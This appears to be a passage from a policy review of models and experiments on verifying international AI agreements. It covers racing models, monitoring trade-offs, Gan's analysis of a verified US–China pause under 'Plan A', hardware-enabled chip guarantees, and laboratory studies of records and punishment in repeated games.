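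Each state has a capability drawn at random from a known range, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The winner uses the technology, which succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. A state gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the level of enmity if its rival succeeds. Enmity is above 0 and at most 1. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

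The better performer doesn't always win. A state's chance of winning is given by a contest function,

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is its performance minus its rival's and m is decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20.

Suppose the two states know they are equally capable. If one cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times the size of the cut. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times the enmity. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the state would have won anyway. These effects balance when each state's safety level is 2 / (m × enmity), capped at 1. With enmity at 0.9, both states take full precautions if m is 2. If m is 5, their safety level is 0.44 and the chance of disaster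 is 56%. If m is 10, the chance of disaster is 78%.

If the states learn instead that one is far ahead, the state behind has little to gain from skimping on safety, and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. Making capabilities public therefore reduces the danger when one state is far ahead but increases it when the race is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the reduction outweighs the increase unless the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than each state knowing only its own capability when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When m is 6, a state with a lead of 0.2 has a 77% chance of winning.

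Their model generalises the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which the best performer always wins, as if m were infinite. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information generally makes a race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster for two competitors, calculated from their model.

| Highest possible capability | Enmity | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
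|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 1.44 | 0.9 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in the first. When competitors know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if both are weak. When they also know each other's capability, a close match is enough to make them reckless, even if both are strong. If capabilities vary widely, close matches are more common than pairs of weak competitors. In the second row, which uses the same range and enmity as the later simulation, the two kinds of knowledge are almost equally dangerous in the limit. So making capabilities public does not always do much harm, even in a very decisive race.

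Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War examples. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and had 40 by the time it learned in 1961 that the Soviets had four. The launch of Sputnik is an opposite example, in which a public demonstration that the two countries were close made the United States speed up its own satellite programme. These examples show that the mechanisms are plausible, but there are too few of them to test the model.

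In both models, the information is about the states' capabilities rather than their compliance with an agreement. Neither state has promised anything, so neither can use what it learns to check a promise or to make its own restraint depend on its rival's. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information would play a different role if agreements were possible. Their result is therefore not an argument against verification itself, but it matters for compliance records that also reveal capability.

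Under an agreement that leaves both governments free to continue, declarations of large training runs would show each one roughly how close its rival was. This should reduce the danger if AI development is not very decisive. If it is highly decisive and the two countries are nearly level, each might respond to the other's declarations by cutting its safety testing.

### How suspicion can feed on itself

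In Coe and Vaynman's model, how much monitoring a deal needs and how much a state can tolerate depend on fixed payoffs. Daley argues that in practice each can change in response to the other. A government that fears espionage restricts the data it provides. Its rival then becomes less sure that the government is complying, and politicians and officials in the rival state who dislike the agreement use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first government more afraid of espionage.

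Daley thinks AI will speed up this cycle because it makes harmless-looking data more revealing. A series of summary reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine either with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. A government also has to worry about what future AI systems will be able to infer from data its rival stores today. Governments may therefore be less willing to accept a more capable monitor.

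Demands for proof are partly political. Seismologists can estimate how large an underground nuclear test must be for their instruments to detect it, but they can't decide how much risk a government should accept. Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. They were right, but how practical this was depended on the geology, the construction work and the other traces it would leave. Daley expects similar disputes over how large a hidden training run monitors must be able to find.

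He describes the cycle without measuring it, and it need not go on for ever. If each demand for access led to another half as large, the total would be only twice the first demand. The total would grow without limit only if each demand led to another at least as large. Nobody yet knows which case would apply to AI.

### Separating the proof from the secret

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability, which means that monitoring should reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible. The inspected state should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley wants a technical body to measure how much information each method leaks, including when someone repeats a query many times or combines the answers with other data. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes a method of this kind, in which an AI system answers questions about secret code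 while leaking no more than about 80 bits a session.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a filter raises the maximum safe level of monitoring. If a deal needs t to be 0.71 and openness is unsafe above 0.6, a filter that raised the limit to 0.75 would make the deal possible. The filter would not have to stop every leak. One that did would remove the trade-off, and Coe and Vaynman's first result would apply. Daley's remedy therefore addresses the right obstacle, but there are several reasons to doubt that it would be enough.

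A rival may refuse to be watched because the information that would show its compliance is itself the secret. Daley builds on the idea of "demonstrable control" over collected information, from Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). That paper points out that no technique can help in this case. If inspectors need to know where a country's military bases are, they have a list of targets. A list of large data centres would be similar, unless satellites had already found them all. Under the declaration agreement, a filter that hid all information about capability would also hide the warning that the agreement is meant to give.

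A filter also works only where someone has installed it. It could limit what a declared chip reveals about a declared run, but inspectors looking for undeclared chips have to enter buildings that the state says are irrelevant, and those may hold the most secrets. Better satellites would help more here because they raise the chance of detection without requiring new access, so they avoid the trade-off.

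Both sides also have to trust the filter. Vaynman compares a human inspector, who can look around and remember what she sees, with a fixed camera whose view and resolution the parties can agree on in advance. The inspected state has to know how the camera works to be sure that it records nothing else, which is easier with old and familiar technology. Vaynman rated AI poorly here because governments keep their algorithms secret and cannot easily predict what those algorithms will reveal, and concluded that using AI for monitoring would make agreements less likely. The monitoring state, meanwhile, worries that its rival might use the filter to hide a breach. If so, it will ask for more monitoring to compensate, and the minimum will rise along with the maximum.

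The states could give the raw data to a third party that reports only whether each is complying. Daley proposes a secretariat that the two governments would run jointly. Coe and Vaynman accept that a neutral monitor would remove the trade-off in principle, but each state would have to believe that the monitor would report cheating and that its rival had not infiltrated it. The United States, for example, reportedly used the UN inspectors in Iraq for its own intelligence work.

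Daley also disagrees with Coe and Vaynman about politics. Coe and Vaynman think domestic opposition to arms control is powerful mainly because the trade-off is usually severe, so that each side refuses the monitoring that would satisfy the other's hawks. They therefore expect a good filter to remove much of the opposition. Daley expects opponents to find new objections however good the filter is, and claims only that it would slow the cycle. For this reason he wants governments, companies and independent scientists to test monitoring methods together before anyone has taken a negotiating position, and to agree in advance on what would count as evidence of a weakness. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades, and Daley doubts there will be that much time for AI.

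## Models of a verified pause in AI development

A country that discovers cheating needs time to act. Earlier models mostly take that time as given. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates it for an agreement in which two rival countries stop improving their most advanced AI systems and each checks that the other has stopped. The time shrinks during the pause, even if both countries comply.

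### Plan A

Gan's model tests Plan A, which the AI Futures Project set out in *AI 2040* in July 2026. The research group, headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, pause in 2035 when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

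Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the two governments would check on each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country hiding the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

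Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, thinks the two countries should finish within a decade or two, because arms control agreements tend to lapse, hidden projects make slow progress, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let someone train a dangerous system on hardware too small to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a pause with no fixed end date, lasting until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Plan A would make all AI research public, while the 2025 agreement would restrict research that advances the most capable systems.

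### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Gan's model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs more than six months to catch up. When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs is

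ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. Suppose the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 13.2% of it each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points. The follower gains 16.6 points a month at first, which would close the gap in six months if it kept up that speed. But after six months it is still 31 points behind, and it needs another six to close the rest.

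In Gan's full model, compute doubles every six months and better AI speeds up AI research. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from estimates by the AI Futures Project, and inferred from them that diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

The leader could therefore pause alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead. In Gan's simulations, this reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A mutual pause can last longer, and a 36-month one reduces the chance to 2.3%. These figures assume that the first country to complete its AI programme ends the danger from the other's, for example by intervening to stop it. If the follower also completes its programme, the risk is still 79% after a mutual pause of 24 months.

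### How much monitoring a pause needs

To find out whether the two countries would agree to a pause and keep to it, Gan uses a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs for each country:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| Country advances | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control over the outcome is worth another 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race.

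Each country pays for monitoring before it decides whether to comply. If one country cheats, monitoring exposes it at a random time. If that happens within the response window, the other country restarts its own programme and both receive the payoff R. Otherwise, the cheating country receives T. Compared with complying, a country that cheats gains 0.7 if it is not detected in time and loses 1.5 if it is. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

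Detection can be this unreliable because a failed attempt costs the cheat about twice as much as a successful one would gain. To reach 32% within the window, the two countries need at least

ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / response window

findings a month, where a finding is a discovery of cheating. With a window of 12 months, this is 0.383/12 = 0.0319, or one finding every 31 months on average while a country is cheating.

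The agreement also has to be worth its cost. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 times the monthly rate of findings. Neither will pay more than it gains from mutual restraint, so the rate can be at most

(C − R) / cost of monitoring = 1.5/27 = 0.0556.

The required rate is below this ceiling, so a pause is possible at the start.

A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which might worry a government unsure how much its rival wanted to win. Holding the cheat's chance of success to 10% would take 0.192 findings a month, more than three times the ceiling. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from the pause on monitoring, an attempt at the start would succeed 51% of the time. The agreement therefore depends on the rival not wanting to try, and the monitoring can ensure that only if the rival's payoffs are roughly the ones Gan assumes.

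### Why the time to respond shrinks

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later must make the same amount of progress but has more compute to do it with.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
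| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The required monitoring rate reaches the ceiling at month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the pause was worth.

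The gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same throughout the pause, so it is a poor guide to how much time either has to respond. A fixed deadline for inspectors to find violations is also unsafe. One year is barely fast enough at the start, but a follower that begins cheating at month 12 catches up in less than nine months. Inspectors would have to find violations faster as the pause went on, or the countries would have to restart development sooner.

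Another option is to limit the supply of chips, since the window shrinks only because compute grows. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. In *Plan A*, a post about further work on the scenario, co-author Larsen (2026) suggests studying a version that holds AI back mainly by limiting compute instead of algorithms. He thinks this would be easier to enforce. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant guessed that heavy restrictions on chips alone might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

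Making research public has the opposite effect in Gan's model, because it speeds up diffusion. Halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. This supports restricting research, but secrecy doesn't remove the danger of a breakthrough. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on a few chips, and each could then run it without the other knowing.

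### What would make the pause last longer

Cheaper monitoring keeps the pause workable for longer. At half the cost, it remains workable until month 31.8, after which a cheat could no longer catch up before the scheduled end of Gan's 36-month pause. At twice the cost, the two countries would never agree to a pause. Acting quickly on a finding also helps. Delaying the restart by one month moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and delaying it by two months moves that date to month 10.9.

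Gan's baseline cost of monitoring may be much too high. At the start of the pause, each country spends 0.86 on monitoring, more than the 0.8 it would spend developing AI in a race. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that verification hardware might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a data centre. If this hardware were the main expense, cost would hardly limit the pause.

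Monitoring may harm a state more by exposing its secrets than by its expense. Coe and Vaynman consider this exposure the main obstacle to arms control, but Gan leaves it out. A state might therefore refuse further monitoring even when it had ample money for it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that near-term research and policy work could reduce both the expense and the security concerns.

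Gan also considers a verified agreement that both countries will do the same amount of safety research. In the simulations, this lowers the risk of catastrophe from a 36-month mutual pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game raises C from 2.5 to 2.6 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries can afford more monitoring, so the pause remains workable until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%. Because the 10% is an assumption, the extra months only illustrate the possible size of the effect.

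When the two countries are more evenly matched, a pause can't last as long, and often it can't happen at all. If diffusion supplied only 41% of the follower's initial progress and its own research supplied the rest, a pause would be workable only until month 2.5. A follower that had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, a pause could at least begin.

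If the two countries are equally capable, a country that cheats moves ahead immediately, so how long they can sustain a pause depends on how large a lead it needs to win. They cannot sustain one if a six-month lead is enough, but they can sustain one until month 12.4 if winning takes a lead equal to 12 months of progress at full speed. This matters for Plan A, which would let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders before a five-year pause.

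### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. Avoiding catastrophe accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 gained from a mutual pause, so a government that put the risk at 10% whatever anyone did would gain only 0.6. By Gan's formulas, deterring that government from cheating would take 0.092 findings a month, but it would accept the burden of only 0.022. Disagreement about the risk is likely. Semafor reported that Plan A had already drawn criticism from people who want faster AI development and dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

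A very high risk can also undermine a pause, because a country that discovers cheating may be unwilling to restart development. In the main example, that country gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is believable. Gan also tries the risks from the simulations, in which a race leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. At first the leader would rather let the follower win than join such a race, so the follower has nothing to fear from detection. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the threat believable, and the pause is then workable until month 10.4. If development at full speed carried a 25% risk instead of the 75% Gan assumes, the threat would be believable from the start, but both countries would gain so little from pausing that the agreement would fail almost immediately.

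The dates also depend on what counts as winning. Gan treats the leader as having lost once the follower overtakes it. But if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it before then, perhaps for a military or cyber attack.

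In Gan's model, the follower also cheats with its whole AI programme. That assumption fits a country that falsifies the records of its declared data centres, but under Plan A a covert project would have only hidden chips. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of compute, so in the simplified example above, a follower using 1.5% of its compute would take about 26 months to catch up instead of 12, even if it could still learn freely from the leader's work. Its window would probably shrink more slowly as well, because a hidden project would struggle to double its chips every six months. The AI Futures Project's figure of more than a decade and Gan's 12 months therefore conflict less than they appear to, also because the longer estimate includes the time needed to turn a covert project into a decisive advantage.

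Gan assumes that every finding is true and that both countries see it, so the figures leave out the effects of false alarms. Gan also considers each review of the agreement separately, although countries that expected to renew it might have more reason to comply. As in ordinary repeated games, racing by both countries remains an equilibrium even when every condition holds.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but does not give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Gan's result partly supports this objection. At month 18.9 the monitors are no worse than before, but neither country gains enough from the pause to justify the monitoring it now requires. Gan holds the national payoffs fixed, so the model does not show what a new government with different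 aims would do.

### Should chips enforce the rules themselves?

Gan's agreement relies on the threat to restart. Governments could instead build the limits into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares both kinds of agreement, each using a secure processor attached to every major AI chip. Under a verification-based agreement, the processor proves what the chip has done, and other states retaliate if that broke the rules. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the processor blocks forbidden computations, such as training a large model that has not passed certain safety checks. The rules change only when all or most of the participating states sign an update.

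Verification alone leaves each state with a large stock of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, the states could use all of these chips for forbidden work at once, and the race might be faster and more dangerous than it would have been without an agreement. Aarne and Petrie call this a compute overhang. Larsen mentions a similar criticism of Plan A by Tom Davidson, who compares the accumulated compute to dry tinder. In Gan's model, the overhang grows every month. If the rules were built into the chips, a state that wanted to leave would have to start making chips without the processor, which would give the others time to react.

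Aarne and Petrie nevertheless conclude that verification-based agreements would probably be more stable overall. In their model, mutual compliance is worth 1, and losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Neither state wants to cheat if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × cheat's chance of winning < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as a cheater's chance of winning is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%. Other things being equal, the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first cheater the smallest advantage. Under verification, the other side can use its own chips freely as soon as it detects cheating, so the cheater's chance of winning stays fairly close to 50%. Under built-in rules, a state that had secretly found a way around the locks could race ahead while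 its rivals' chips were still locked. It could also refuse to sign the update that would unlock them.

Retaliation would come too late, however, if a technology were so fast that a breach lasting hours could decide the outcome. Built-in rules would then be safer. Aarne and Petrie did not find such a fast technology plausible in 2025. In most cases, Gan's windows are much longer than hours. For example, two years into the pause, a follower with as much compute as the leader would still need more than a month to close a six-month gap.

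Built-in rules can also give some states power over others. If every major state has to approve updates and old rules expire, one state can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If a majority can approve updates, it can write rules that cripple the chips of a state it dislikes. The processor may also be unable to detect a dangerous computation, because misuse often depends on what someone does with the result. Aarne and Petrie suggest a more limited form of enforcement, in which each chip would need a licence to keep running and the authorities could refuse to license any that a government claims to have lost.

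In Aarne and Petrie's model, a higher risk of catastrophe always makes the agreement more stable, whereas in Gan's a high enough risk can destroy it, because nobody dares to respond to cheating. Aarne and Petrie avoid this problem by assuming that a betrayed state always races and that defeat is as bad as catastrophe. They admit that a real state would probably prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI, which would make cheating more tempting in some cases. Gan's assumption seems more realistic here.

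They also differ on which country is harder to persuade to join. Gan assumes that a pause preserves each country's share of control. If the leader would have 55% of control in a contested race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the pause, and the last workable date falls to month 10.8. Aarne and Petrie assume that an agreement is worth the same to both countries, so the leader has more reason to stay out. Plan A looks more like Aarne and Petrie's case, since an enforced tie would benefit China, which is behind in the scenario. They suggest that the lagging country could offer the leader concessions to join.

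## Laboratory experiments: what people do when conduct is recorded

In a repeated game, restraint and racing can both be stable, and theory alone doesn't settle which one people will reach. Economists have studied this by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play such games in a laboratory. They randomly assign people to versions of a game that differ only in what players can find out about each other or how they can respond to what they learn. If people behave differently in different versions, the difference in rules is probably the cause.

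### Records among strangers

Camera and Casari (2018), in *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games*, put 120 students from two American universities into anonymous groups of four. In each round the computer paired the members at random and made one of each pair a seller and the other a buyer. If the seller kept her good, both players got 8 points. If she handed it over, she got 2 and the buyer got 20. After every round the game had a 93% chance of continuing.

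A seller always loses 6 points by giving, so she gains only if others give to her when she is a buyer. If everyone gives until somebody refuses them and then refuses forever, one refusal soon spreads through a group of four. Camera and Casari calculated that this threat can sustain full cooperation if the chance of another round is above about 81%. Both full cooperation and no cooperation were therefore possible without any records.

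Some groups played without records. In others, a buyer could pay 1 point to add the seller's choice to a public record, which the seller's later partners saw for free. In a third version, the computer kept a complete record of everyone's choices, and a seller could pay 1 point to see the buyer's record. Both kinds of record covered the last six rounds and contained no false entries.

| | No records | Buyers pay to report | Sellers pay to look |
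|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who gave | 48.2% | 37.5% | 49.4% |
| Sellers who gave in the first round | 51% | 45% | 51% |
| How often players paid | – | 24.5% | 12.1% |
| Group's gain per round after fees (maximum 12) | 5.78 | 4.01 | 5.69 |

Neither kind of record raised cooperation. Paid viewing made no measurable difference, and cooperation was almost 11 percentage points lower with the public record. This drop is statistically significant (p = 0.031, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time). The fees explain little of the lost earnings, since they took only about 4% of the possible gain.

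Players did act on what they learned. When a seller paid to look and found that the buyer had mostly cooperated, she was about 41 percentage points more likely to give. Camera and Casari suggest three reasons why this was not enough: players used the records unevenly, the fee may have put some off, and a recorded refusal was ambiguous. A seller who refused might have been selfish or might have been punishing an earlier refusal. A log showing that a state had resumed a weapons programme would be similarly ambiguous if it did not show who had broken the agreement first.

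The public record was also very incomplete. A player was a seller in about three of any six rounds, and buyers reported about a quarter of sellers' choices, so records averaged less than one entry. Buyers reported 33% of the times a seller gave but only 16% of refusals, which made the group look more cooperative than it was. Reporting only the refusals would have supported cooperation more cheaply.

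The record may also have weakened the group's own way of enforcing cooperation. After a first refusal, players without records became about 42 percentage points less likely to give, but those with the public record became only 23 points less likely. Perhaps they relied on the record for punishment, though it contained too little information to serve that purpose.

### When records did raise cooperation

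In *Endogenous Monitoring through Gossiping in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kamei and Nesterov (2020) suspected that the fee was to blame, and that reports would do more good if they lasted. They had 360 students at the University of York play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, with a new random partner each round and a 95% chance of another round. If both players cooperated, each got 25 points, and if both defected, each got 10. If only one defected, the defector got 30 and the cooperator got 5.

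After each round, players in most of the groups could report what their partner had done, and the reports were always true. Reporting was free in some groups and cost 1 point, less than a penny, in others. In some groups only the partner's next partner saw the report, and in others all later partners did.

Free reports increased cooperation substantially. Without reporting, players cooperated 46.5% of the time in the first round and 35.2% overall. These figures rose to 67.7% and 49.7% when the next partner saw free reports, and to 71.8% and 58.2% when all later partners saw them.

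The fee of less than a penny cut reporting from 72% of choices to 21% when only the next partner would see the report, and cooperation was not significantly higher than without reporting. When all later partners could see the reports, players paid to report only 28% of choices, yet first-round cooperation reached 65.6%, nearly as high as with free reports. Players took time to learn to cooperate under this arrangement, and cooperation was significantly higher than without reporting only in the second half of the experiment.

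An incomplete record can therefore work if it accumulates. After ten rounds, a player in the last of these groups would have about three reports on file, whereas Camera and Casari's record dropped anything more than six rounds old. The comparison is inexact because, as Kamei and Nesterov (2024) point out in *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, only buyers could report in the earlier experiment, and the fee was larger relative to what a pair could gain by cooperating (1 point out of 6, instead of 1 out of 15).

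Records don't help in every experiment of this kind. Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, concluded that information about a partner's past may not improve cooperation by itself, and estimated that some players always defect. Still, the effect of such a small fee is a good reason to prefer records that build up automatically, as logs from AI chips might, over ones that rely on people making the effort to report.

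### Punishment when the record can be wrong

In the experiments above, players could punish someone only by refusing to cooperate, and the records were always true. Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, let players fine each other and introduced errors into the record. They put 339 students into groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and either kept or contributed all of them. A contribution paid 10 tokens to each of the three members, leaving the contributor with a net loss of 10. Each member earned 20 tokens if nobody contributed and 30 if everyone did.

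The record was accurate in half of the groups. In the rest, players knew that each contribution had a 10% chance of being recorded as no contribution, but a failure to contribute was never recorded as a contribution. Some groups could not punish. In others, a player could spend a token to take 3 from another member, up to that member's earnings for the round. In groups with severe punishment, each token spent took away 6, and a member's losses could exceed the round's earnings.

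| Punishment | Contribution, accurate record | Net earnings, accurate record | Contribution, record with errors | Net earnings, record with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.59 | 22.80 | 4.04 | 22.02 |
| Ordinary | 12.40 | 23.66 | 9.60 | 19.10 |
| Severe | 17.61 | 25.45 | 16.04 | 23.48 |

When the record was accurate, severe punishment left people significantly better off than no punishment (p = 0.035), while ordinary punishment made no significant difference. When the record contained errors, members of groups with ordinary punishment earned less than the 20 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

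It is less certain that ordinary punishment left these groups worse off than no punishment. The fall from 22.02 to 19.10 is not significant in a test on group averages (p = 0.319), but the loss is significant at the 5% level in a regression on all the individual rounds. In tests on group averages, ordinary punishment with errors did significantly worse than ordinary punishment without errors (p = 0.024) and severe punishment with errors (p = 0.033). Severe punishment with errors left people about as well off as no punishment.

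Ordinary punishment more than doubled contributions even when the record had errors, but these groups did badly because they spent so much on punishing. Players spent an average of 1.45 tokens a round on it, compared with 0.64 when the record was accurate, and each token spent destroyed four in total. Contributions added 4.8 tokens to the average player's earnings, and punishment removed about 5.7. One reason for so much punishment is that even if all three members always contribute, the record shows at least one of them as a non-contributor in 27% of rounds.

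Players who were fined after keeping their tokens tended to contribute in the next round, while those who were fined despite contributing tended to contribute less. The second group was already doing what the fine was meant to encourage, and had just learned that contributing would not protect them. Ambrus and Greiner also cite Hopfensitz and Reuben, who found that punishment promotes cooperation when it makes people feel ashamed or guilty but not when it makes them angry.

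Punishment discouraged contributors less when they could blame it on a recording error. In the regression estimates, each point of punishment made a correctly recorded contributor about 10 percentage points less likely to contribute again, compared with about 2 percentage points for a wrongly recorded one. Fining someone whose record is clean therefore seems to do more damage than fining someone because of a recording error. Ambrus and Greiner suggest that errors also weaken the effect of punishment on people who really did keep their tokens, because they may expect to be fined even if they start contributing.

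On average, the fines were too small to make contributing profitable in a single round. With ordinary punishment and errors, a recorded failure to contribute cost a player up to 6.7 tokens, while a contributor could expect to lose about 1.8. The difference of 4.9 tokens is less than half the 10 tokens that a contribution cost. Even with severe punishment and an accurate record, the difference was only about 8. Those who contributed were presumably also thinking about later rounds, or about what was fair.

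*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) independently found a similar result by varying how accurately players could see each other's contributions. Players kept punishing when the information was poor, and this could leave their group worse off. The 50-round experiment is stronger evidence that errors cause lasting harm, because the games in the 2010 study were shorter, and in short games punishment often costs more than it gains even with perfect information.

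Both experiments gave people a faulty record and no way to improve it. Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2017), in *Self-governance in noisy social dilemmas*, let 240 students, in groups of four, buy better information. A player who paid nothing saw another member's true contribution half the time and a random number otherwise. Paying for one step raised the accuracy to 75%, and paying for two made it perfect. In 95% of cases players bought either perfect information or none.

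Members who bought no checking punished somebody in 14% of rounds, compared with 44.7% for those who bought some. So most people who wanted to punish preferred to check first. Members also cooperated more when checking was cheaper. They contributed about 15 out of a possible 20 units when each step cost 0.2 units of the experimental currency, and about 11 when it cost 1 unit.

In some groups, players could see who had bought information before they decided how much to contribute. These players contributed more when the others had bought more, much as a visible commitment to inspect deters cheating in the inspection game. But making purchases public did not raise average contributions, and when information was expensive, groups with public purchases contributed the least. Perhaps seeing that nobody was checking encouraged people to keep their money.

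### Who decides on the punishment

Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, tested whether taking punishment decisions away from individuals helps. They put 480 students into groups of five for 20 rounds, again with either an accurate record or a 10% chance that a contribution would be recorded as zero. Each member would earn 50 points if nobody contributed and 75 if everyone did.

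In some groups, each member could spend 5 points to take 15 from another. In others, a member lost 60 points if at least three of the other four voted to punish them, and each of those four then gave up 5. In the rest, the computer picked one of the four at random to decide for all of them.

| Average net earnings | Each member decides | Majority vote | One chosen member decides |
|---|---|---|---|
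| Accurate record | 53.72 | 65.18 | 49.61 |
| Record with errors | 50.92 | 57.97 | 45.93 |

Voting did significantly better than either alternative, with or without errors. It stops punishment out of spite or revenge, but it can't correct a false entry, because all the voters see the same record. With errors in the record, members who appeared as contributors lost an average of 2.1 points a round when individuals decided and 0.2 when the group voted. Those who had kept their points lost about the same either way. Voting still did not protect contributors from mistakes in the record, and errors reduced earnings significantly only in the voting groups.

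The success of voting on punishment may depend on players staying together for a while. Ambrus and Greiner mention an experiment by Van Miltenburg and colleagues in which voting produced less cooperation than individual punishment when players changed partners every round. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) report in *Information-sensitive Leviathans* that whether people want a central authority to do the punishing depends heavily on how well they can observe each other.

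A record can miss real cheating or make a contributor look like a cheat. Ambrus and Greiner cite Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, who found that the two kinds of error undermine cooperation about equally, but that people dislike false accusations more when given a choice. Negotiators may therefore be tempted to accept a system that misses too much cheating.

Detection also has to lead to a response. In an experiment by Sousa (2010), the power to punish did not promote cooperation when punishment of free-riders was unlikely to take effect. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, studied a game in which one player could take money from another and a third could punish the taker. Potential takers responded strongly to the chance of punishment but little to the size of the penalty. The third player was influenced by the quality of the evidence and not by how much harm the taker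 had done.

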